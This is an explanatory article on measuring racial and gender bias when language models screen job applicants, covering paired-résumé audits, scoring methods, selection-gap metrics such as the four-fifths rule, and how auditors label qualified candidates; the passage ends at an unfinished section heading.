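# Measuring demographic bias in language-model decisions about hiring and other allocations

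## Hiring decisions, discrimination and the use of language models

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that generates text in response to a user's input. It can translate a letter, summarise a report, or assess from a job advertisement and a résumé whether an applicant suits the job. Employers who receive more applications than they can read could use such assessments, so researchers have begun to test whether the assessments change with an applicant's race, gender or other group membership.

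Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a working example from real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they know, the district uses no algorithms of its own to evaluate applicants. Their model received the job requirements, a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. It summarized the applicant's qualifications in prose, rated experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and gave an overall recommendation ranging from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told a model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one job posting and one candidate profile, and accepted only a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. A recruiter can also give the model several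 candidates together and ask for a ranking or a shortlist.

AI screening of job applicants predates language models and includes other methods. A conventional screening algorithm learns from people's ratings of past applications to predict how people would rate the next applicant. A language model needs only a description of the task, not past ratings. Gaebler and colleagues consider it closer to a human evaluator for that reason, and they expect its distortions to be harder to predict.

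Claims about adoption usually concern AI hiring software in general, not language models specifically. Gao and colleagues, relaying a 2026 account of a lawsuit against the software company Workday, write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) use its AI-powered screening software. This figure covers only one vendor, and it doesn't show how many applicants the software rejects or whether a language model does any of the scoring.

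### Two kinds of harm and two kinds of discrimination

Hiring is an allocation task, in which a limited good, such as an interview, a loan or aid money, goes to some people and not others. A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids a decision-maker to use in such a task. For US employers, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that it also covers sexual orientation and gender identity. A separate statute protects workers aged 40 or older.

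Researchers speak of allocational harm when a model's decisions deprive members of a group of a good such as a job. Representational harm is harm by portrayal, as when a model makes every nurse in its stories a woman and every surgeon a man. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the two under separate headings. They also need separate tests, because a model could write balanced stories and still pass over women for interviews, or choose fairly whom to interview and still write stereotyped stories.

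US employment law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that an employer treats a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a rule produces unequal results even though it mentions no protected attribute. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites two cases from 2019 that show the difference. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that allegedly had a disparate impact on women. The other case accused a retail chain of disparate treatment, alleging that employees at two stores had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

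A language model can produce both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Scoring the same résumé lower under a Black applicant's name is disparate treatment. A model that ignores names but marks down career breaks may have a disparate impact, rejecting more women than men even though it gives the same score to résumés that differ only in name. Whether marking down career breaks is defensible depends on whether they are related to job performance. An experiment that varies only the names can detect disparate treatment, but it cannot settle that question.

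### The experiments on human employers

In a paired-résumé audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership and compare the decisions. According to Gaebler and colleagues, social scientists and government agencies have used this method, also called a correspondence experiment, for at least fifty years to study landlords and prosecutors as well as employers.

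The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or an African American-sounding name. Employers who called back reached a voice mailbox with a greeting recorded by someone of the matching race and gender. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, it took about 10 résumés with a White name to get one callback, and about 15 with an African American name. White names thus drew 50 percent more callbacks, which the summary equates with about eight more years of experience. Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5 percent for Black names. A stronger résumé also raised callbacks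 more for White names than for African American ones.

Kline and colleagues sent many applications to each of the same companies to find out whether this kind of discrimination is spread evenly across employers or concentrated in a few. They chose 108 large employers from among Fortune 500 companies and their subsidiaries, and applied to as many as 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They normally sent eight applications to a vacancy, in four pairs a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name. The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

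Later papers quote the callback gap from this experiment, the difference between the two groups' selection rates at the screening stage, as either 2.1 or 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. The main estimate is 2.1 points, from a regression that adjusts for the applicant's sex, age, education, club membership and pronouns, and for the region and phase of the experiment. The unadjusted gap is 2.0 points.

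The 1.6 figure is harder to trace. Gao and colleagues call it a "within-employer gap" that remains after conditioning on employer and occupation, but the article by Kline and colleagues contains no such estimate. It does report numbers close to 1.6, but they measure other things. One is the racial gap for a reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no club or pronouns on his résumé, in a regression that lets the effect of race vary with those details. Another is the average racial gap across firms in one version of a fitted statistical distribution. A third is the penalty for listing an LGBTQ club among White applicants.

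There is also little reason to expect the gap to shrink after conditioning on the employer. Nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of Black and White names, so the 2.1 points already come from comparisons within employers. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. This is about the same size as the human gap of 2.1 points, although they describe it as larger.

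Percentages can also mislead when given without their base. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points in 2004 and 2.1 in 2022, but as a relative advantage it was 50 percent and then 9 percent, which looks like a collapse in discrimination. The relative figures differ more because Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back nearly three times as often as Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Different employers and kinds of job may account for some of the remaining difference, and the two experiments alone cannot establish a trend.

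Discrimination also varied considerably among firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, expecting to be wrong about roughly one of them. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes follow-up work on which firms these are. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Apparel stores, for example, leaned towards women and wholesalers of durable goods towards men. An auditor who finds no average gender gap in a language model should keep in mind that preferences in different occupations can cancel out in the same way.

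The experiment also provided evidence on automated screening, though of the kind that preceded language models. Eighty-three of the 108 employers ran their hiring websites through outside providers, which often advertise automated screening as a way to promote diversity. The racial gap varied little between providers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 between firms. Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some firms discriminated more than others. They report that providers explain 0.1 percent of the variation between firms, but their standard deviations imply about 10 percent, so the published figure looks like a decimal-point error. The conclusion still holds at 10 percent, but less strongly.

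### What a randomised name can and cannot show

Selection rates among real applicants cannot by themselves show discrimination, because the groups may differ in experience, training or other things an employer has reason to care about. Gaebler and colleagues found that, among 801 real applicants, their model gave the top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White applicants, although the estimates were imprecise. The model might have favoured them, or they might have been stronger teachers, and the ratings alone could not show which.

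Randomly assigning names to résumés rules out differences in résumé quality as the explanation. The résumés under Black names and those under White names are then equally good on average, so a difference in callbacks larger than chance would produce must come from the name. The experiment does not distinguish between employers who dislike Black applicants and employers who believe they are less productive on average, because both produce the same gap in callbacks. Treating applicants differently for either reason is normally disparate treatment under US law.

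In audits of human employers, the paired applications are alike only on average. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues randomly varied the work history, schooling and layout of every application. A language model that handles each request separately has no record of the previous one, so an auditor can give it the same résumé twice with only the name changed and see, for each résumé, whether the decision changes.

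The experiment measures the effect of the name, which can signal more than race. Distinctive names differ in the income and education of the parents who choose them, so an employer who reacts to "Lakisha" may be reacting to a guess about social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this. Kline and colleagues looked for it by comparing first names within each combination of race and sex. If class mattered much, some Black women's names, for example, should have done worse than others, but the differences they found were no larger than chance would explain. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed small effects. Each of the 76 first names had about 1,100 applications, too few to reveal a difference of a percentage point or so between names.

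First names also suggest age. Both teams picked first names common among people born between 1974 and 1979, such as Todd, Jill, Tamika and Jermaine. Kline and colleagues gave their applicants randomly chosen birth dates, so age could not differ systematically between the races. If an auditor puts these names into a prompt without any dates, the model may infer different ages for different names.

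Surnames can also suggest foreignness or religion. Kline and colleagues' list of distinctively Black surnames includes Pierre, Francois and Jean, which are common in Haitian families, as well as Muhammad. Their White list includes Yoder, Stoltzfus and Hostetler, which have strong Amish and Mennonite associations. A recruiter in Chicago may miss some of these associations, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of text containing such names, so checks made on human employers may not hold for it. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state the race and gender of each fictitious applicant, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. This confirms that the models recognized the intended race and gender, but it doesn't rule out that they also inferred other traits, such as foreignness or religion.

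A null result in a name experiment does not rule out bias. If a screening system deletes every name before it scores a résumé, the experiment would correctly find no effect, but the college, the wording or the previous jobs could still reveal the applicant's group and influence the score. Kline and colleagues add that an audit of first contacts can miss bias that appears only at the interview, or only among applicants more or less qualified than the fictitious ones.

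### Three choices in every audit

Researchers who apply this design to a language model have to decide which signal to vary, what to ask the model and what to compare its answer with. Gao and colleagues varied only the applicant's first and last name. Gaebler and colleagues also changed titles and pronouns. They replaced the applicant's college with one drawn at random from three Texas universities, so that the new name would not conflict with attendance at a historically Black college or a women's college.

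The kind of gap a study can find depends on what it asks the model. A yes-or-no answer reveals a preference only if it is strong enough to change the decision, while a rating from 1 to 5 can reveal a preference too slight to deny anyone an interview. Gao and colleagues accordingly report differences in callback rates, in percentage points, and Gaebler and colleagues report differences in average rating, in standard deviations. Converting between the two measures requires information about what rating an employer would require for a callback.

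The simplest comparison is between a model's decisions on the same résumé under different names, which shows whether the name made a difference. Comparing the resulting gap with that of human employers shows whether replacing the recruiter would increase or reduce discrimination, provided the human figure comes from similar jobs and a similar stage of hiring. An auditor can also compare each decision with a separate record of whether the candidate was qualified. Without such a record, the audit would not detect a problem with a model that accepts every applicant, because its decisions don't vary by name.

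## How model answers become selections, and how group gaps are calculated

A language model that screens applicants returns text, such as "Yes" or "4". Software converts these answers into numbers, which the employer uses to decide whom to interview. An auditor can look for a gap between groups in the answers, the numbers, or the final selections. Groups with the same average number can still have very different selection rates.

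### From an answer to a relevance score

The employer, or whoever writes the screening software, first chooses a set of relevance labels, which are the answers the model may give about a candidate's fit, and assigns each one a number. "Yes" usually counts as 1 and "No" as 0, while ratings from 1 to 5 keep their own values.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt stops just where the label belongs, these probabilities show how close the model came to giving each of the other labels. The software rescales the labels' probabilities so that they add up to 1, and combines them:

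*relevance score = sum over all labels of (probability of the label × number attached to it)*

When the possible answers are "Yes" and "No", the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A model that gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No" and the rest to other words produces a score of 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

Suppose a model rates two candidates from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, so the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. For the second, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the score is 3.9. The employer selects the highest-scoring candidates until the quota, the fixed number of places, is full. If there is one place, the first candidate gets it. If the software kept only the most likely rating, both candidates would get a 4, and the employer would need another way to choose between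 them, such as a coin toss or the date of application.

The method comes from document search. *Beyond Yes and No* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) had a Google model rank documents by their relevance to a query, using eight public test collections. The researchers scored the top ten results on a scale where 1 is the ideal order. Yes-or-no labels averaged 0.477 and ratings from 0 to 4 averaged 0.502. When the researchers ignored the probabilities and ranked documents by the rating the model wrote, the score fell to 0.445 because many documents tied. Discarding the probabilities therefore lowered the score more than asking a yes-or-no question did. Results levelled off with scales finer than 0 to 4 and declined once the scale reached 0 to 9.

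Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, but an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly, with the model's random variation switched on, and average the answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which examines models that grade other models' writing, found that these averages agreed with human graders better than a single answer given with the variation switched off. In one setting, the correlation with human grades was 0.666 for the averages and 0.635 for the single answers.

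*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that models that reason in writing before they answer often put most of the probability on one label, so the average lies close to the most likely label. The probabilities at the last step may therefore add little to the label, and an auditor would have to repeat the whole chain of reasoning to find out how firm the judgment was. All three studies measured accuracy on documents or written answers, and none tested whether a more accurate ranking of applicants is also more even-handed.

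### How labels and cut-offs change who gets a place

The choice of labels can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose a model is certain to rate Carla 4, but assigns Dana probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Dana ranks first, with an average rating of 4.1 to Carla's 4.0. If the employer asks for Yes or No instead, and the model answers "Yes" whenever it would have given a 4 or a 5, Carla ranks first, with a 1.0 probability of "Yes" to Dana's 0.7. The order changes even though the model's assessment of each candidate is the same. If one group's résumés more often produced uncertain ratings like Dana's, the choice of labels would affect that group's chances even though nobody had mentioned the group.

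In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared several answer formats on four recent models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by starting with résumés that met every requirement, then removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably to a change of three qualifications, followed by ratings from 1 to 5 and then shortlist-or-reject decisions. For a software job, one model, MiniMax-M3, shortlisted every version of the résumé every time, even though its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones.

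The same score also means different things in different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off score that best separated the résumés it shortlisted from those it rejected. This was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The first two models would therefore normally shortlist a résumé they scored at 60, while the other two would normally reject it. Even the best cut-off did not always reproduce a model's own decisions. Its accuracy, averaged over shortlisted and rejected résumés, was 98.7 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

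A cut-off selects everyone above a fixed score, so the number of interviews varies. A quota fixes the number of interviews, so a candidate's chances depend on who else has applied. Two candidates who score 4.2 and 3.9 both pass a cut-off of 3.5, but if they are competing for one place, only the first gets it. Under the US federal guidelines on employee selection, EEOC (2024), evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it, as a quota does.

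### Gaps in selections

A group's selection rate is the number of its candidates who get a place divided by the number who applied. The most direct measure of a group gap subtracts one rate from the other:

*demographic parity gap = selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B*

At the screening stage this is the callback gap of the résumé experiments on human employers. A second measure, the equal opportunity gap, leaves out everyone who is unqualified:

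*equal opportunity gap = share of A's qualified candidates who get a place − share of B's qualified candidates who get a place*

The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap can differ. Suppose groups A and B each have ten candidates, of whom six are qualified in A and three in B, and the employer selects four qualified candidates from A and two from B. The demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points in favour of A, because 40% of A's candidates and 20% of B's were selected. The equal opportunity gap is zero, because two thirds of the qualified candidates in each group were selected. The accuracy of the equal opportunity gap depends on how accurately the auditor has labelled who is qualified.

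US practice compares selection rates by division:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group*

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally taken as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's commentary on the 1978 guidelines, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, gives the example of an employer who hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5. The commission calls the rule a rule of thumb for directing its attention to serious discrepancies and says it is not a legal definition of discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises research on algorithmic fairness for confusing the rule with the legal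 definition.

Researchers sometimes change the formula. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides the selection rate of a disadvantaged group by that of a group the auditor has designated as privileged. If the employer selects 60 percent of the disadvantaged group and 40 percent of the privileged group, this version gives 1.5 and does not flag a disparity. Under the guidelines, the divisor is the higher rate, whichever group has it, so the group labelled privileged gets a ratio of 0.67.

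The ratio also depends on how many people the employer accepts. A model that advances more than 80 percent of every group will always pass the four-fifths rule. The commission's commentary gives the hypothetical example of a rule against applicants with arrest records that excludes 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of White applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio, because the sample is large and the difference matters in practice.

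In experiments on human employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give Black names an impact ratio of about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The contact rates in Kline and colleagues' later experiment give 0.92, which passes, although the experiment was large enough to leave little doubt that the gap is real.

### Allowing for chance

When there are few selections, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, Black applicants would have had the higher selection rate. The commission would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone, though it might if the pattern continued.

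DCI Consulting Group (2010) names two significance tests as the usual ones. The first, called the Z test or the two-standard-deviation test, divides the gap by the amount of random variation that one would expect if group membership made no difference:

*Z = (rate of A − rate of B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/number in A + 1/number in B)]*

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together. A Z beyond 2 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Z is 0.5 for the employer who hired 16 White and 3 Black applicants, and 3.1 for the one who hired 48 and 12. The second test, Fisher's exact test, suits small numbers. It holds the number of places and the size of each group fixed, and calculates how often a random draw would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

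Two early statistical papers examined the errors that result from applying the four-fifths rule without such a test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the rule can often detect an impact that doesn't exist and often miss a real one. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated the exact chances of both errors when the number of places is fixed in advance, as under a quota. The problem persists in audits of language models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), where a vendor compared language models with its own product, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.774 (±0.071) for GPT-4o and 0.809 (±0.040) for DeepSeek R1. Given those margins, both ratios could be on either side of the rule's 0.8 threshold.

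An auditor who invents the applicants can submit another hundred thousand résumés at little cost, and with enough of them a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The size of the gap then matters more than whether it passes a significance test.

According to The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned in July 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not remove the ban on unjustified disparate impact, which is in the Civil Rights Act itself, and auditors could still calculate the ratio.

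### Gaps in scores

Many audits of language models stop before anyone selects a candidate. They compare relevance scores, most often by subtracting averages:

*average score gap = mean score of group A − mean score of group B*

Other measures compare the full distribution of scores. Earth mover's distance is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's, where movement is the number of scores moved times how far they move. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how easily someone could guess a candidate's group from the score alone, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Both measures show how much the groups differ, but not which group the model favours.

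The rank-biserial correlation ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. The auditor pairs every candidate in A with every candidate in B and counts who scores higher:

*rank-biserial correlation = (pairs in which A's candidate is ahead − pairs in which B's candidate is ahead) / all pairs*

The correlation runs from −1, when every candidate in group B is ahead of every candidate in group A, to +1, when the reverse is true. Tied pairs count for neither group but stay in the total. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that models declared a tie in every comparison between applications that were identical except for one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. If 90 of 100 pairs tie, A's candidate wins six and B's wins four, the correlation is +0.02, but an auditor who dropped the ties would report +0.2.

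### One pool, several quotas

These measures can differ widely for the same pool. For example, group A has four candidates who score 0.6 and one who scores 0.1, while all five candidates in group B score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the average score gap is zero. With a quota of two, both places go to A, giving selection rates of 40 percent for A and zero for B. Across the 25 possible pairs of one candidate from each group, A's candidate scores higher in 20 and lower in five. The rank-biserial correlation is therefore (20 − 5) / 25 = +0.6, and its positive sign correctly indicates A's advantage in this case.

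Suppose A's candidates instead score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, while B's scores stay the same. The means are still equal, and A's candidates still fill both places under a quota of two. But they now score higher in only 10 pairs and lower in 15, so the correlation is −0.2, in favour of B. With a quota of eight, the employer selects all five candidates from B and three from A, so the selection gap also favours B.

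| Quota | Selection gap in the first pool | Selection gap in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points in favour of A | 20 points in favour of A |
| 2 | 40 points in favour of A | 40 points in favour of A |
| 4 | 80 points in favour of A | none |
| 5 | 60 points in favour of A | 20 points in favour of B |
| 7 | 20 points in favour of A | 60 points in favour of B |
| 8 | none | 40 points in favour of B |
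| 9 | 20 points in favour of B | 20 points in favour of B |

The distances between the groups' score distributions do not resolve the matter. Earth mover's distance is 0.16 in the first pool and 0.28 in the second, but it does not indicate which group the difference helps. Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum in both pools because no candidate in group A has the same score as any candidate in group B.

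In a pool with only two groups, the rank-biserial correlation is exactly twice the selection gap averaged over every possible quota, from one place up to the whole pool. In the first pool the gaps average 30 points in favour of A, so the correlation is 2 × 0.30 = 0.6. In the second they average 10 points in favour of B, which gives −0.2. A candidate ranked third gets a place under every quota of three or more, so averaging over quotas amounts to averaging ranks, and the correlation depends only on the two groups' average ranks. But an employer uses only one quota, and in the second pool the favoured group changes with the quota, so no single summary of the scores can give the right answer for every quota.

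Chance alone can also produce a large gap in a small pool. If an employer filled two places at random from five candidates in group A and five in group B, both places would go to the same group 44 percent of the time, producing a selection gap of 40 points. A gap of that size in a single pool is weak evidence of bias, so auditors simulate many pools.

### Whether score gaps predict selection gaps

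*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested how well the score-based measures predict gaps in actual selections. The researchers used ten open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. All ten are now old, and most were small even by 2024 standards. The researchers calculated relevance scores using Zhuang and colleagues' method, filled the places from the top of the ranking, and compared each group with a reference group.

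In the first task, the models answered Yes or No to whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs: software engineer, human resources specialist, financial analyst or retail worker. GPT-3.5 had written six résumés for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success, and the researchers counted those with high chances as qualified. Names signalled the candidate's gender (woman or man) and race or ethnicity (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic). Each pool held eight candidates, one for each combination, and White men were the reference group. A group's selection rate was the share of 1,800 simulated rounds in which its candidate was selected.

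In the second task, the models rated English essays from 1 to 5. The essays argued about part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban in restaurants. The writers were students from ten Asian countries and territories, plus first-language English speakers, who served as the reference group. Each pool contained ten essays, and there were 1,200 rounds. An essay counted as qualified if its human rating was at or above the median.

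The table shows each measure's correlation with the two kinds of selection gap when there was one place to fill. A measure that predicted the gaps perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

| Measure | Résumés: demographic parity gap | Résumés: equal opportunity gap | Essays: demographic parity gap | Essays: equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
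| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap was a poor predictor of selection gaps. Neither of its correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero, and its correlation with the demographic parity gap stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 when the quota was raised to as many as five places. In some cases a group had almost the same average score as White men but a larger selection gap than groups whose averages differed more. Using the average gap to rank the ten models by fairness would have tended to rate more biased models as fairer. Every measure except the rank-biserial correlation also understated White women's disadvantage relative to White men.

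Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions explains the difference between the tasks. The résumé scores were strongly skewed, with most high and a few extremely low. The low scores pull down a group's average, but those candidates would not have been selected anyway. Selection depends on small differences among the top candidates, which barely change the average. Group A in the first worked pool has the same shape, with four good scores and one very bad one. The essay scores were more symmetrical, so a group with a higher average usually also had more essays near the top.

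The experiment cannot establish that hiring itself produces skewed scores, because the two tasks also used different labels. Zhuang and colleagues had already observed that scores for relevant documents cluster near 1 when there are only two labels, even when a scale from 0 to 4 can distinguish those documents. Rating the same résumés from 1 to 5 might have reduced the skew and made the average gap a better guide. The tasks also differed in how the groups were formed. The résumé task varied names, while the essays came from people with different command of English, and a real difference in quality can shift a whole distribution, which any of the measures would detect.

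Part of the 0.86 for the rank-biserial correlation is built in, because the researchers calculated the measure and the selections from the same models' scores, and both depend only on the order of those scores. With two groups and an average over all quotas, the agreement would be perfect by arithmetic. Their pools contained eight or more groups and they looked at quotas from one to five, so a perfect match was not guaranteed, and the second worked pool shows that the two can even have opposite signs. A high correlation was still to be expected. The paper does not report a harder test, which would calculate the measure on one set of résumés and predict the selections from another. The failure of the average score gap is more informative because arithmetic did not dictate it. An auditor who knows the quota can skip both measures by simulating the selections and reporting the gap directly,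 as Cyberey and colleagues did to obtain their benchmark.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of how language models treat academics of different regions and status, repeats the warning that measures based on predictions can miss gaps in allocation, but cites earlier work for this. Roy and colleagues' results make the warning plausible for 2026 models, because the models' scores changed while their shortlisting decisions stayed the same. However, Roy and colleagues did not test which measure of group gaps best predicts who gets a limited number of places.

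## How auditors decide who is qualified

An experiment that changes only the name on a résumé can show that a model treats identical candidates unequally, but not whether its mistakes affect qualified people in one group more than in another. To measure that, an auditor needs a suitability label for each candidate, which is a separate record of whether they are qualified. The equal opportunity gap relies on these labels because it compares only qualified candidates. Auditors take the labels from past hiring decisions, human raters, the occupation on the résumé, résumés written to a set quality, or another language model. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that common fairness measures assume the labels are true, and that researchers often acknowledge the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

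### Past hiring decisions

With real applications, the easiest way to label applicants as qualified or not is to use the employer's own decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the vendor's comparison, relies on these decisions. If the employer discriminated, the labels reflect that discrimination. Job performance would be better evidence, but as Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed.

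*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a biased hiring manager whose old résumé scores become the labels. Suppose such a manager assessed ten candidates in group A and ten in group B, and six in each group were truly qualified. The manager approved all six in A and two unqualified people as well, but only three of the six in B. An auditor who treats the manager's approvals as suitability labels would misjudge both of these models:

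| Model | Selected | Equal opportunity gap by the manager's labels | True equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects exactly the qualified candidates | 6 in A, 6 in B | 25 points in favour of B | none |
| Copies the manager | 8 in A, 3 in B | none | 50 points in favour of A |

The model that selects exactly the qualified candidates appears biased against A, because it rejects two of the eight people the manager approved in A and none of the three in B. The model that copies the manager appears fair because it selects everyone with a favourable label, but it misses half of B's qualified candidates. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) calls this a "false impression of fairness".

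If the manager had overlooked people in B but approved nobody unqualified in A, the faultless model would have shown no gap. For a model that makes mistakes, the true gap depends on how many of the overlooked people it selects, and the records don't identify them. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated the range of possible results. They studied criminal justice, where the records show who was arrested rather than who committed an offence, but the same arithmetic applies to hiring. Suppose the records list 30 qualified people in group B, and a model selects 20 of them (67 percent) along with 10 people listed as unqualified. If the records overlooked 10 qualified people, the true share of qualified people selected is between 20 out of 40 (50 percent) and 30 out of 40 (75 percent), depending on how many of those 10 the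 model selected. If the model selects 67 percent of A's qualified candidates, the gap could be anywhere from 17 points in favour of A to 8 points in favour of B.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They asked what would follow if White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but more of the White defendants' offences went unrecorded. In most of the scenarios they considered, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than those calculated from the records.

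Biased labels also affect models that learn from them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment that changed a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, in shares ranging from none to all, and trained models on the results. This harmed fairness more than reducing the group's share of the data did. An off-the-shelf language model has not learned from a particular employer's decisions, but if the employer trains it further on them, it could learn to repeat any bias they contain.

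### Human raters

Auditors can instead ask people to read the résumés again. The usual check on their labels is kappa, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, asked three annotators whether the candidate matched the job in 61 job-profile pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was only 0.167, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Raters would get this value if, for example, they agreed 60 percent of the time when chance alone would produce 52 percent.

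Raters can agree more closely on other tasks. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of training to apply the scale the same way, their kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. That is still only moderate agreement, and these experts had a defined skill to look for. Raters who are asked "Does this person match the job?" each have to decide what matters.

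Disagreement between raters matters even if no rater is biased. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates in group A are qualified and 20 of 100 in group B, and the raters mislabel one candidate in five at random. They will label 68 people in A as qualified, 64 of them correctly, and 32 people in B, 16 of them correctly. A model that selects exactly the candidates who are truly qualified will then appear to accept 94 percent of A's qualified candidates and 50 percent of B's. The auditor would report a gap of 44 points in favour of A, although neither the model nor the raters favoured either group.

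Very high agreement can be misleading too. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters kept 924 of 927 labels that an OpenAI model had given to features such as seniority. But they saw the model's label before recording their own, and a recruiter in a hurry may accept the label shown. They also gave feedback only on selected candidates and features. The paper therefore does not present the figure as accuracy against an independent standard.

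### Occupation categories and labels from other models

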